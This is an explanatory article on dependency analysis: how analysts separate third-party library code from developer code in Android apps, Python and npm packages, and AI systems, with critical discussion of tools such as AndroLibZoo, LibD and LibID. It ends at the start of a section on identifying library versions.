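# Separating third-party from first-party components: dependency analysis in software packages, AI models and AI tools

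## What library code, developer code and AI components are

Dependency analysis identifies the components of a program, where each came from and which of them rely on which. It exists because most programmers use ready-made code for common jobs such as logging, encryption or fetching a web page, and write the rest themselves. The ready-made part is called library code, or third-party code, and the part that the application's own developer wrote is called developer code, or first-party code. In AI systems, developers can also reuse a trained model, someone else's modification of that model, and functions that run on another company's computers.

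Much of this work relies on static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it. The method needs little enough computation to apply in bulk. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) used it to find the software development kits (SDKs, libraries that companies supply for purposes such as advertising) in hundreds of thousands of phone apps. Static analysis finds code that could run, so its results may include components that the developer never switched on. It can also miss code that arrives encrypted or that the app downloads later.

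### Packages and the graph they form

Libraries are distributed as packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number. Their makers upload them to a registry, a central download site such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers install these packages. The developer lists the packages they want in a manifest, a file such as package.json or Cargo.toml, and for each one gives an exact version or a range, or leaves the version open. A program called a package manager reads the manifest, chooses compatible versions, and downloads the packages along with any others they depend on. Most package managers then write a lockfile, which records the exact version chosen for every package.

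The manifest therefore lists what the developer requested, while the lockfile records what the package manager installed. In one project that Gamage and colleagues excerpt, the manifest allows a parser from version 11.1.0 upwards, within limits, and the lockfile lists 11.1.1. The lockfile also includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents, which makes it possible to detect a changed file. Lockfile formats differ between package managers, even within a language. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* now defines a common format for Python.

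A package that the manifest names is a direct dependency. A transitive dependency arrives because another dependency needs it. Requests, a popular Python library for HTTP (the protocol by which programs exchange web pages and data), shows the difference. Its own manifest, of which Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, keeps a copy, names four packages. Two of them are urllib3, which handles the connections, and certifi, which supplies the list of authorities whose security certificates a program should trust. An application that uses Requests gets both:

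```
application ──> requests ──> urllib3
                   │
                   └───────> certifi
```

This is a dependency graph with four nodes, where each node is a component and each arrow means "uses". Requests is a direct dependency of the application. The other two are transitive dependencies, so the application's developer may never have heard of them. The graph also doesn't show which versions are installed. The manifest of Requests allows any urllib3 from version 1.26 up to, but not including, version 3, so the developer can find the application's exact version only by checking a lockfile or the installed files.

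Real graphs grow quickly. Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2023), in *AndroLibZoo*, give the example of a single Android library that brings 12 transitive dependencies with it. Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage*, measured the amount of borrowed code across 14,042 releases of 142 popular npm libraries. Their measure is a simple ratio,

λ = L_dir / L_own,

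where L_dir is the number of lines in a library's direct dependencies and L_own the number of lines its own authors wrote, leaving out tests. For libraries under 10,000 lines the median was 2.5. It rose to 7.7 once they added the first level of transitive dependencies. Larger libraries borrowed very little, about 3% of the size of their own code, so there is no single typical share.

Researchers long repeated that common libraries contribute over 60% of the code in whole Android applications. *An Investigation into the Use of Common Libraries in Android Apps* (Li, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2015) cites this figure as a preliminary finding by Wang and colleagues. Its own measurement of 10,000 apps gave a median of 41%, but the true share was probably higher because the study counted only the 1,113 libraries on its strictest list. Both figures describe the app market of a decade ago and are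 best treated as historical.

### Why analysts separate library code from developer code

The first reason is running time. An Android app ships as one file with all its library code inside, and an analyser that doesn't separate this from the developer's code has to process both. Li and colleagues reason that if 60% of the code is library code, over half of the computing time and memory is wasted. That makes the crude assumption that time and memory are proportional to code size, and libraries may well take more than their share. Samhi and colleagues point out that libraries make heavy use of polymorphism, where one call can lead to any of several functions, and an analyser designed not to miss any possible call has to follow them all. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports that most of the tools it tested could handle only about half of 1,000 apps, and that only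 126 apps worked with every tool. The test does not show how many of those failures were due to libraries.

A static analysis tool cannot determine which path a program will take, so it treats every path as possible and reports some leaks that never occur. Analysing more code produces more of these false alarms. Some correct reports are also unwanted, because an advertising library may legitimately send data to its maker. Samhi and colleagues write that researchers therefore commonly analyse only developer code, assuming that the problems they seek are there.

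Harmless and malicious apps contain many of the same libraries, which may add noise when a malware classifier learns from the whole app. Li and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of MUDFLOW, a detector that looks for unusual flows of sensitive data, on a collection of 15,096 malicious apps. Accuracy was 81.85% with all code included and did not change when they left out 12 advertising libraries. Leaving out 1,113 libraries raised it by only 1.25 points, to 83.10%. With a looser list of 5,509 names, some of them probably not libraries, accuracy was 83.01%. They take the small drop as a sign that an imprecise list does harm, but a difference of 0.09 points is weak evidence for that.

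The case is stronger in clone detection, where an analyst checks whether one program is a copy of another. On Android the usual target is the piggybacked app, an existing app that someone has republished as new after adding code, often malicious. Li and colleagues treated a pair as suspect when the two apps shared at least 80% of their code. One pair of unrelated apps scored 86% with libraries included and 0% without them. Another pair, in which one app was a copy, scored 47% with libraries, because the copier had swapped one advertising library for another to collect the revenue, and 84% without them. In a larger sample, false matches were the bigger problem. Of 1,100 pairs above the threshold, 71 fell below it once libraries were removed, and the ten of these that the researchers checked by hand were not copies. Of 761 pairs that had scored under 50%, only two rose above the threshold,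 and both were real copies.

Clone detection is also used to find duplicated code that makes a project hard to maintain. *Unveiling Code Clone Patterns in Open Source VR Software* (2025) reports that third-party libraries sometimes account for most of the duplicates in a virtual-reality project. SteamVR, a common library in that field, contributed exactly the same clones to four projects. The developers of those projects cannot tidy up the library's code, so a report that mixes library clones with clones in their own code is of little help to them.

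The last reason is to know who must fix a fault. In January 2026 an advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, described a flaw in the urllib3 library. According to OSV's *GHSA-38jv-5279-wg99* (2026), when a server redirected a request, urllib3 would unpack the whole compressed reply even if the application had asked to read it piece by piece. A hostile server could exhaust the machine's memory by sending a small file that expands enormously. urllib3's maintainers had to fix the library, which they did in version 2.6.3, and developers of affected applications had to upgrade or switch redirects off. If the flaw had been in developer code, the application's own developers would have had to fix it.

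The urllib3 flaw is also a reason not to analyse developer code only, since a tool that skips libraries would have missed it. Analysts who hunt for malware or copies can often discard library code once they have found it, but those who look for vulnerabilities need to keep it and label it. Both groups must first separate library code from developer code, and the oldest method for that is a list of known package names.

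### The components of an AI system

A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its outputs. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) similarly divide the parts of an AI system into symbolic and trained components. Scripts, prompt templates and configuration files are symbolic, meaning that people or machines wrote out their logic and a reader can infer from the contents what they will do. Weights and everything made from them are trained, and according to the paper, inspection alone does not reveal how they behave.

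Few developers train a model from nothing. Most begin with a base model, one that somebody else has trained and published, and turn it into a derived model. There are several ways of doing so:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, which changes the weights.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains on top of a frozen base model, one whose own weights stay as they were. It can sit in a separate file. A tool such as Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* takes the name of a base model and a folder with an adapter, and writes out one complete model.
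- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory.
- Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. The two need not have any weights in common.

Hugging Face is the main site for publishing open models, roughly like PyPI for Python packages. Its equivalent of a package manifest is the model card, a text file with some machine-readable fields at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, one field names the base model or models, and another can give the relation as finetune, adapter, quantized or merge. These four labels don't include one for distillation.

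The resemblance to a manifest is limited because the arrows mean different things. In a dependency graph, an arrow means that one component uses another. Cesarano and Monperrus pair this with a lineage graph, in which an arrow means that one model or dataset was the raw material for another. Two components can be linked in one graph but not in the other. An application that uses Requests stops working if someone deletes Requests from the machine, but a fine-tuned model runs without its base model because its file already contains a full set of weights. An adapter stored in its own file is useless without its base, so that link belongs in both graphs.

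Two further components serve AI agents, which are systems in which a model carries out tasks by calling other programs. The first is a tool server, a program that offers functions for the model to call, such as searching a customer database. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widespread standard for connecting such servers, a server may be either a process on the developer's own machine or a remote service, in which case the developer never receives the code.

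An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a specific task. Anthropic (2025), the AI company that devised the format, made it an open standard in December of that year. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder with one instruction file, called SKILL.md, and allows scripts, reference documents and templates beside it. Skills can have ordinary software dependencies, and *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that developers publish skills without the lockfiles and automatic checks of mature package registries. The scripts still run with the user's privileges.

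### A support assistant, and three questions to ask of its parts

Suppose that an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' messages, and that its developer puts one together from five parts.

| Part | Who made it | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own code | The shop's developer | Source code |
| Requests, the HTTP library | Its open-source maintainers | Source code, and four more packages |
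| A fine-tuned open model | A company that started from another laboratory's base model | A large file of weights |
| An adapter | A contractor, who trained it on the shop's old support conversations | A small file of weights |
| A remote tool server for tracking parcels | A delivery firm | A network address and a list of functions |

A customer writes to ask where a parcel is. The developer's code passes the message to the model, with the adapter loaded, and the model outputs a call to the tracking function. The code uses Requests to send that call to the delivery firm's server, then passes the reply back to the model, which writes the customer's answer. If the answer is wrong or a customer's address leaks, the cause may lie with any of the five suppliers, or with the laboratory that made the base model, a company the shop has never dealt with.

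An analyst can ask which components are present (the inventory question), which part of the finished product belongs to which supplier (the boundary question), and what each part does (the inspection question). Requests is a good place to start because it is a conventional library, the kind of component engineers built their tools for.

Requests is easy to inventory because the manifest lists it and the lockfile records its exact version and hash, along with the four packages installed with it. Anyone can check that hash against PyPI's *Requests* page, which lists hashes for both files of release 2.34.1.

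In Python, a file called RECORD can help separate library code from developer code. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording installed projects* specifies one line for each file that a package installed, with its path, a hash of its contents and its size. If the package is Requests, for example, a file on the list belongs to Requests, and a hash that no longer matches shows that the file has changed since installation. However, installers may omit RECORD, and this method also depends on the library's files staying separate on the disk.

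Programmers can inspect the source because it is public and small, a compressed archive of 142.8 kilobytes. Reading it can answer quite precise questions. For example, the urllib3 flaw affects only code that reads replies piece by piece and leaves redirects on, and the source shows how Requests sets both options when it calls urllib3. Reading is less reliable for finding faults that nobody has described yet. OSV lists more than sixty affected releases of urllib3, and the faulty code was public in all of them.

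## Identifying libraries from package names and declared dependencies

Every class (a named unit of code) in an Android app has a full name made of fields separated by dots, such as com.example.mypackage.MyClass. The last field names the class, and the fields before it name its package. In Java, the language used for much Android code, a package is a group of classes rather than a bundle that developers download. By convention, a company starts its package names with its internet domain written backwards, so Facebook's classes begin with com.facebook. An analyser can therefore guess who wrote a class without reading its code.

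The simplest way to find library code uses these names and a list of packages known to belong to libraries, which analysts call a whitelist. It takes three steps:

1. Extract the full name of every class in the app.
2. Look for an entry on the list with which the class name begins. The match has to end at a dot, because otherwise com.example would also match com.examples.Main.
3. Label the class as library code if there is such an entry, and as developer code if there isn't.

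The last step is only safe if the list is complete, since any library missing from it ends up as developer code.

### Lists made by hand and by counting

The early lists were short. According to Samhi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues compiled a list of 73 package names by hand, and Grace and colleagues listed 100 libraries they found by screening apps drawn at random from a collection of 100,000. *Large-scale Third-party Library Detection in Android Markets* argues that such lists need constant maintenance and will still be incomplete, because new libraries keep appearing. Lists with a narrow purpose are easier to maintain. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* describes Exodus Privacy, a non-profit organisation that maintains an open database of rules for one kind of library, the trackers that collect data about users.

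Li and colleagues replaced the manual work with counting. They reasoned that a package found in many apps is probably a library, and collected the package names in 1,455,516 apps from Google Play, keeping at most the first three fields of each. This gave 676,674 different names, of which 19,725 occurred in more than ten apps. From these they removed 613 names with only one field, 1,461 with a single-letter field (a sign that a tool had renamed the code) and 919 that were the beginning of a longer name on the list. That left 16,732 candidates.

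Frequency alone is a misleading sign that code is a library, because a dataset can contain many versions of the same app. Samhi and colleagues point out that AndroZoo, a research collection of Android apps, holds 20,715 versions of one app, com.slideme.sam.manager. A simple count would rank that developer's own code not far below the twenty most common libraries in Li and colleagues' study, the twentieth of which appeared in 31,537 apps. Piggybacked apps inflate the count in the same way.

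Li and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem, so they also compared code. For each candidate name they drew ten random pairs of apps that contained it, and calculated how similar the two packages were and how similar the two whole apps were. Both calculations count methods, the individual functions inside classes:

similarity = max( identical / (total − new), identical / (total − deleted) )

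Here "identical" counts the methods that are exactly the same in both apps, "deleted" those found only in the first app, and "new" those found only in the second. "Total" is the sum of these three plus the number of methods that have the same signature (name, inputs and output) but different contents. Since total − new is the number of methods in the first app and total − deleted is the number in the second, the formula gives the fraction of the smaller app's methods that are identical in both. If apps with 100 and 400 methods have 80 identical methods, their similarity is 0.8.

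A package name went on the strict list if, in at least one pair of apps, the packages with that name were at least 90% similar and the apps as a whole were at most 10% similar. The first condition checks that the name stands for the same code in both apps, and the second rules out copies and new versions of a single app. The strict list contained 1,113 libraries. Relaxing the limits to 60% and 40% produced 5,509.

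The app with 20,715 versions is a stronger objection to ranking by frequency than to the finished list, because most pairs of its versions would fail the second condition. The method is still weaker when one developer has reused private code in several different apps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this case but expected it to matter little in such a large collection.

Estimates of how many names on these lists are really libraries differ widely. Li, Riom and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Impact of Common Libraries for Android-related Investigations*, confirmed 984 of the 1,113 names, or 88%. However, they looked up only the names found in fewer than 100 apps, so they seem to have counted the more common half as libraries without checking. In an earlier draft of the AndroLibZoo paper, Samhi and colleagues checked 50 names from Li and colleagues' data and found that only two were libraries.

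The estimates are compatible because they concern different lists. The draft used all 5,926 names in Li and colleagues' online repository, and drew its sample after setting aside the 1,722 that AndroLibZoo also covered. If those 1,722 are all libraries and the sample is typical of the rest, about a third of the 5,926 names are correct. The true share may be slightly higher, because some old libraries may have disappeared from the web before anyone searched for them.

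### How AndroLibZoo collects its names

AndroLibZoo collects library names from the repositories where developers get their libraries, rather than inferring them from finished apps. Samhi and colleagues assume that most Android developers use Gradle, a build tool and package manager, and that Gradle gets libraries mainly from the Maven and Google repositories. Maven identifies a library by a group, a name and a version, as in com.squareup.okio:okio:3.3.0. AndroLibZoo keeps only the group, here com.squareup.okio, and treats it as a package name.

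| Source | Names found | New names | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven index | 69,316 | 69,316 | 69,316 |
| Google's repository | 235 | 219 | 69,535 |
| Transitive dependencies | 15,089 | 342 | 69,877 |
| Build files of open-source apps | 463 | 103 | 69,980 |
| Gradle plugin portal | 6,515 | 6,027 | 76,007 |
| After prefix reduction | | | 34,813 |

Finding the transitive dependencies took by far the most work. Maven can print the dependency tree of a project but not of a library in a repository, so the researchers generated a dummy project for each library version, with that version as its only dependency, and had Maven print the project's tree. They did this for all 10,069,375 versions because two versions of a library can have different dependencies. They abandoned any request that took more than 30 seconds, and Maven returned 9,312,664 trees (92.5%). The job ran for 21 days on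 a 96-core server, with 70 processes in parallel.

All this added only 342 names. The paper doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that Maven has to be able to download a library's dependencies, and most of them are in the Maven repository too, so their groups were already in the index. The trees also record which library needs which. That would have been valuable for a dependency graph, but a list of names discards it. The 7.5% of trees that failed probably don't matter much, since the set of 15,089 names had stopped growing after ten days.

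Samhi and colleagues then tried to copy the source code of 4,464 apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, and succeeded for 3,425. They searched each project's Gradle build file for the commands that declare dependencies. Of the 463 names they found, 360 were already on the list. This is better evidence of the list's coverage than the dependency trees, because it comes from what app developers requested. It is weaker evidence for closed-source libraries such as advertising SDKs, which open-source apps tend to avoid.

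Most of the remaining additions came from the Gradle plugin portal. Gradle plugins are mainly build tools that do not end up inside the app, so many of these entries will never match anything. They do little harm, but they make the size of the list a poor measure of its coverage. "Gradle" is the most frequent field after the opening one, with 680 occurrences. The paper takes this as a sign that Android libraries are well represented, though it may just reflect the number of build tools.

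Finally, the researchers removed 41,194 names that began with another name on the list. If com.example is listed, com.example.subpackage is redundant, because the shorter name already matches all the subpackage's classes. Li and colleagues kept the longer name instead, arguing that a short one is more likely to occur in unrelated code by accident.

### Five class names, classified by prefix

Suppose an online shop has an Android app whose own package is com.parcelshop.app, and an analyst uses a list with two entries, com.squareup and com.google. The app and list are invented, but the package names in the third and fourth rows come from documented cases.

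| Class name | Matching entry | Label | True origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| com.parcelshop.app.MainActivity | none | developer code | developer code |
| com.squareup.picasso.Picasso | com.squareup | library code | library code |
| okhttp3.OkHttpClient | none | developer code | library code |
| com.google.update.Receiver | com.google | library code | malware |
| a.b.c | none | developer code | unknown |

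The third label is wrong because a library's name in the repository can differ from the names of its classes. A developer who wants OkHttp, a popular library for web requests, declares com.squareup.okhttp3 in the build file, but the class names in the app begin with okhttp3. The AndroLibZoo draft examined the twenty most frequent package names that its list had failed to filter. Eight belonged to three libraries, and two of those libraries, okhttp3 and okio, were missed because of this mismatch. Python's RECORD file avoids the problem by listing the installed files.

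In the fourth row, the analyser relies on a package name, which anybody can choose. Li and colleagues mention DroidKungFu, a family of Android malware that hid its code in a package called com.google.update. A tool that skips everything under com.google would also skip this malware.

An obfuscator probably produced the name in the last row. Names like it made up 11% of all package-name occurrences that Samhi and colleagues extracted from 2021 and 2022 apps. A list of library names can't identify renamed libraries, so finding them requires comparing the code.

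### Whether the list is accurate by construction

Samhi and colleagues call AndroLibZoo "accurate by construction" because every entry comes from a place where people publish or declare libraries. That supports the claim that somebody has released a library or build tool under each name, but not that every class whose name begins with an entry is library code.

The 732 entries with a single field are one source of error. Some are distinctive, such as riddley, but Li and colleagues excluded all one-field names because developers also use plain words like "debug" and "mobile" for their own packages. Such a word on the list would match unrelated developers' code. However, excluding every one-field name means missing widely used libraries such as okhttp3 and okio. The 732 entries are few enough to check by hand.

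Broad entries are more numerous. Almost half the names on the list (17,172) have two fields, and a two-field name often covers everything a company has written. Longer names can also be this broad. Li and colleagues' strict list includes com.google.android, and Google Maps has the package name com.google.android.apps.maps, so prefix matching would label Google's own code in its own app as library code.

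An analyser can avoid this by exempting the package name that the app declares as its own, but developers often use more than one. The AndroLibZoo draft considers a stricter rule, keeping only the app's declared package and discarding everything else, but rejects it because a company's departments and the frameworks used to build apps may use different names. Twelve of the twenty frequent names examined in the draft were not libraries, and the rule would have discarded them.

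A more basic problem is that whether code is third-party depends on who made the app, which a list of package names doesn't show. For example, a class under com.squareup is third-party code in the shop's app but first-party code in an app by Square, which publishes it.

Watanabe, Akiyama and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on the Vulnerabilities of Mobile Apps associated with Software Modules*, used the developers' digital signatures on Android apps to identify private libraries, which a developer writes for their own use. They classed a library as private if all the apps that contained it had the same signature. Only 2% to 5% of the libraries they detected were private, so mistaking private libraries for third-party code may cause little error on average. The error would be concentrated in apps from companies that share a lot of code between their apps, where an analyser could skip much of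 the first-party code it was meant to examine.

A package can have the correct name and still contain modified code. In a sample of 500 malicious repackaged apps, Li and colleagues found 65 in which attackers had tampered with the package of Unity, a popular game engine. They also found 57 apparent libraries that called functions in the app's own code. A general-purpose library does not need to do that, so either the app's developers had modified these packages or they were not libraries.

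### What the evaluations measured

The earlier draft of the AndroLibZoo paper includes an evaluation, which the published version leaves to future research. The draft compares AndroLibZoo with the 5,926 names in Li and colleagues' repository on 228,540 apps from 2021 and 2022. Excluding obfuscated names, AndroLibZoo matched 32.7% of the distinct package names, and the older list matched 14.4%. The median amount of code removed from an app was 204,449 statements with AndroLibZoo and 29,778 with the older list. Counting only statements reachable from the app's starting point, the medians were 454 and 0, so removing libraries helps much less when an analyser already ignores unreachable code.

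The draft also reports a test with Difuzer, a tool that looks for hidden sensitive operations and normally uses the older list. On 25,000 apps, switching to AndroLibZoo reduced the median time for inserting markers into the code, one stage of Difuzer's work, from three seconds to one.

These results all measure how much code a list removes, not how much of that code came from libraries, so a list that matched everything would score best. The draft's numbers need particular caution. It started from the same 76,007 names as the published paper but reduced them to 20,162 instead of 34,813. The published list has 5,450 names that begin with org and 2,630 that begin with io. Neither is among the ten most common openings in the draft's list, although the tenth has only 181 names. Neither version explains the difference. A few very short entries may have absorbed the missing names, in which case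 the draft's list would have labelled a great deal of code as library code regardless of who wrote it.

A proper test needs apps in which the origin of each package is already known. The ground-truth dataset from *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) could provide these. The test also needs a current list of libraries. Samhi and colleagues released version 1 of AndroLibZoo on 5 November 2023, so it lacks libraries that appeared later. The collection process is automatic, so others can rerun it.

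### Whether analysers should ignore library code

Most users of these lists want to discard any code that matches, because they assume the faults they are looking for are in the developer's own code. The best argument for discarding libraries is that it makes analysis faster. Li and colleagues ran FlowDroid, a tool that traces whether sensitive data can leak out of an app, on 50 popular apps with a limit of 20 minutes each. It finished 16 of the original apps, and 31 after the researchers removed the libraries. With a limit of an hour, it finished only four more of the originals. One of those four, the TripAdvisor app, took 2,476 seconds with its libraries and 70 without.

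FlowDroid could finish analyzing 16 apps both with and without their libraries. With the libraries removed, it reported fewer leaks in eight apps, the same number in seven and more in one. For the app of the Russian bank Sberbank, the analysis time fell from 152 seconds to 24, but the number of reported leaks also fell, from 74 to 41. Li and colleagues describe the effect on leak detection as slight, which understates the drop for that app. Nobody checked the missing reports, so some may have been false alarms. The one increase, from 416 to 463, occurred because FlowDroid has to treat sensitive data passed into missing library code as still sensitive, which can create additional reports.

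The assumption looks wrong for vulnerabilities. Watanabe and colleagues ran five vulnerability checkers on 30,000 free and paid apps and traced each detection to a library or to the rest of the app. They left out about half of the detections because those were in code the app could never run.

| Apps | Vulnerable apps whose vulnerabilities came from libraries | Vulnerable classes that were in libraries |
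|---|---|---|
| Free, most popular | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Free, random sample | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Paid, most popular | 45.9% | 20.7% |
| Paid, random sample | 52.1% | 50.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, about 70% of vulnerabilities in free apps and 50% in paid apps come from libraries. Those figures are the shares of vulnerable apps in the first column, not shares of vulnerabilities. The second column, which counts vulnerable classes, supports the paper's argument less, but a single app distorts it. A popular paid e-book had a separate class for every page, and the checkers flagged 4,525 of them for the same mistake. Without that book, the libraries' share of vulnerable classes in popular paid apps would be about 33% instead of 20.7%.

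These numbers also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Watanabe and colleagues counted private libraries as libraries. Counting them as developer code instead would lower the last figure in the second column from 50.0% to 40.2%. The apps date from 2014 to 2016, and the checkers reported suspicious patterns that nobody had confirmed as exploitable. Still, an analyst who searched only the developer code in these apps would have missed a large part of what the checkers found.

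Library code can also be useful evidence about malware. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 apps, half of them flagged by at least one antivirus product, using only the names of the common libraries in each app. About 84% of the apps it marked as suspicious had been flagged. However, the classifier may mostly have learned to recognise advertising libraries, since 81% of the flagged apps in another sample were labelled adware, software that displays unwanted advertising.

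Residential proxy malware, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's device, is a clearer example. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) tries to determine which proxy family an infected app belongs to. The same provider's SDK recurs in many otherwise unrelated apps, and the paper argues that this reuse may make attribution possible. Removing third-party code from those apps would remove this evidence of the proxy family.

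Even in malware analysis, the right scope depends on what the analyst wants to find out. If analyzing the whole app is too slow, analysts can analyze the developer's code alone, as long as they don't present the result as a verdict on the whole app.

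## Recognising library code that has been renamed, shrunk or copied

An analyst can identify a renamed class such as a.b.c only from its code. The obfuscator that did the renaming is now usually R8, Google's own compiler for Android release builds. R8 can change library code in several ways:

- Renaming replaces the names of packages, classes and methods with short, meaningless ones.
- Flattening and repackaging move packages or single classes to another place in the package tree.
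- Shrinking deletes code that the app never uses.
- Optimisation rewrites the instructions. In inlining, for example, the compiler copies a short method into the methods that call it, and the short method may then disappear.

### How common renaming is

Samhi and colleagues argued that renaming was still too rare to make name lists ineffective. They sampled 10,000 apps for each year from 2010 to 2022 and measured the share of class names that began with a single-letter package or ended in a single-letter class.

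Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Android Third-Party Library Detection Tools*, counted apps instead. Their detector marks an app as renamed if more than 30% of its names look artificial. A name looks artificial if it has at most two characters, or if it has three to five and isn't in a list of words from real library names. They ran the detector on 77,504 closed-source Google Play apps released since 2022 and on 619 widely used apps.

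| Change | Google Play apps | Widely used apps |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 58.4% | 88.2% |
| Flattening or repackaging | 29.1% | 43.7% |
| Optimisation | 40.7% | 68.3% |

The figure in the second row is probably too low, because in a hand-labelled sample of 100 apps, the detector found only about two thirds of the apps with moved packages. The third row covers only apps that contain version files for their libraries, about half of the Google Play set.

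The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An app counts in full once more than 30% of its names are renamed, so 58.4% of apps could qualify with only about 18% of all names renamed, if all apps were the same size. Samhi and colleagues also included much older apps and ignored two-letter names such as "aa".

Neither study measured how many library classes lose their names, which is what matters for a name list. *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play* (2018), which covered 1.76 million apps, shows why the app-level figure is a poor substitute. Many of the apps with obfuscated code contained it only because their developers had included libraries that were already obfuscated.

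### From code to a similarity score

A tool that recognises libraries by their content usually begins by grouping the app's code into candidate libraries. The easiest way is to treat each branch of the package tree as one candidate, but this fails when an obfuscator has moved the packages. *A Systematic Assessment on Android Third-party Library Detection Tools* (2021) lists tools that instead group code by the dependencies between packages or classes.

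The tool then describes each module by features that renaming doesn't change. An obfuscator can rename a library's own classes but not those of the Android system, which are already on the phone. LibScout (2016) therefore describes a method by its input and output types, keeping the names of system types and replacing all others with a placeholder. A method that takes an okhttp3.Request and a String and returns an okhttp3.Response becomes (X, String) → X, whatever the obfuscator called the two OkHttp classes. Many unrelated methods fit that description, so LibScout combines the descriptions of all the methods in a class into one hash. Other tools use opcodes, which identify the kind of each instruction ("read a field", "call a method") but not which field or method it uses.

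Finally, the tool compares these features with a reference database built from published copies of libraries, and reports a library if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A simple score is

score = matched methods / methods in the reference copy

Suppose a library has 100 methods and the threshold is 0.7. If the obfuscator only renames them, all 100 still match and the score is 1. If the app uses half of the library, shrinking deletes the other 50 methods. Even if the tool matches every remaining method, the score is 50/100 = 0.5, so the tool reports that the library is absent. With a threshold of 0.4, the tool would detect the library, but it would also report any other library that shares 40% of its features with the app.

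In practice, shrinking often removes more code than this. *Context-Aware Functional Modeling for Android Third-Party Library Detection* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that shrinking left 37.7% of a library's methods on average, and only 16.7% when R8 also optimised the code.

### LibD: finding code that many apps share

LibD does without a reference database. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Large-scale Third-party Library Detection in Android Markets*, designed it to look for identical code in many apps:

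1. Join two packages if one contains the other, or if a class in one inherits from a class in the other.
2. Link the resulting groups where one calls another. LibD first removes the app's own code, because that code calls many libraries and would tie them all together.
3. Hash the opcodes in each method, then combine the hashes into one for each class and one for the whole group.
4. Treat groups with the same final hash as copies of the same code, and call that code a library if it occurs at least ten times.

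On 1,427,395 apps from 45 markets other than Google Play, a minimum of ten occurrences yielded 11,458 libraries in 60,729 variants, while a minimum of 50 yielded only 2,350 libraries. The researchers chose ten because LibD then found every library on an older, hand-made list. This guards against missed libraries but not against code wrongly identified as a library.

They also checked 1,000 apps by hand. LibD reported 1,954 libraries there, of which 1,465 were correct, while the apps contained 2,613. Its precision (the share of reports that are correct) was thus 75%, and its recall (the share of libraries present that it found) was 56%. Most studies in this field combine the two into an F1 score:

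F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For LibD this gives 64%. The formula lowers the score for imbalance, so a tool can't score well by reporting every library it knows. However, the researchers had identified the correct libraries largely by looking up package names, so this test is weak evidence of how well LibD recognises renamed ones. In a smaller test that did address renaming, using 100 open-source apps with 159 library copies, LibD missed 13 copies both before and after obfuscation, and its false reports rose only from 6 to 8.

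LibD's hash changes if a single instruction changes, which helps to separate a tampered library from the original. But if shrinking leaves two apps with different parts of the same library, those parts will also have different hashes, and LibD won't recognise that they came from the same library.

### LibID: fitting the remains into the original

Zhang, Beresford and Kollmann (2019), in *LibID*, started from the fact that shrinking only takes code away. LibID turns each class into a set of signatures, one for each block of instructions, and accepts an app class as a candidate for a library class if

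|S_app ∩ S_lib| / |S_app| = 1

where S_app and S_lib are the two sets. In words, everything left in the app's class must also occur in the library's class. Deleting code cannot lower this value.

A class with little code left may fit inside several library classes, so LibID uses integer programming to choose among the candidates. A solver marks each possible pair of a library class and an app class as accepted (1) or rejected (0). It accepts as many pairs as possible, provided that no class belongs to two pairs and that classes from one library package stay together in the app. A slower version, LibID-A, also requires the calls and inheritance between classes to agree.

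LibID then divides the number of matched classes by the size of the library or of the matching app package, whichever is smaller:

M = N_matched / min(N_library, N_app package)

LibID reports the library if M exceeds 0.8 and the matched classes make up more than 10% of the library. If shrinking cuts a library from 100 classes to 50 and LibID matches all 50, M is 50/50 = 1, whereas the simple score would be 50/100 = 0.5. The 10% condition still excludes libraries that have been shrunk very heavily. LibID missed some copies of Guava, a large general-purpose library, because less than 5% of it remained.

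LibID-A identified the library in all 932 shrunken test apps that the researchers generated, while LibScout identified it in 26. But these apps were very simple, and the researchers had used such apps to choose LibID's thresholds. On real open-source apps with both shrinking and repackaging, LibID-A's recall was 45% and LibScout's was 15%.

The researchers then searched 3,958 apps from the Google Play charts of April 2017 for versions of OkHttp with a known flaw. The flaw let an attacker bypass certificate pinning, a check that an app is talking to the right server. LibID found a vulnerable version in 393 apps, nearly 10%, more than a year after the flaw became public. LibScout found one in 295. These results are unusually trustworthy because OkHttp contains its version number as text, and most obfuscators had left it there. The count is a minimum, since nobody could check apps that all the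 tools missed. It also doesn't show how many apps an attacker could exploit, because an app can include a vulnerable version without calling the faulty method, as three of Google's own apps did.

### Finding the version

The OkHttp search depended on knowing the version, which is harder to identify than the library itself. Two consecutive releases may differ by a few lines, and if shrinking deletes those lines, the app contains no evidence of which release it uses.

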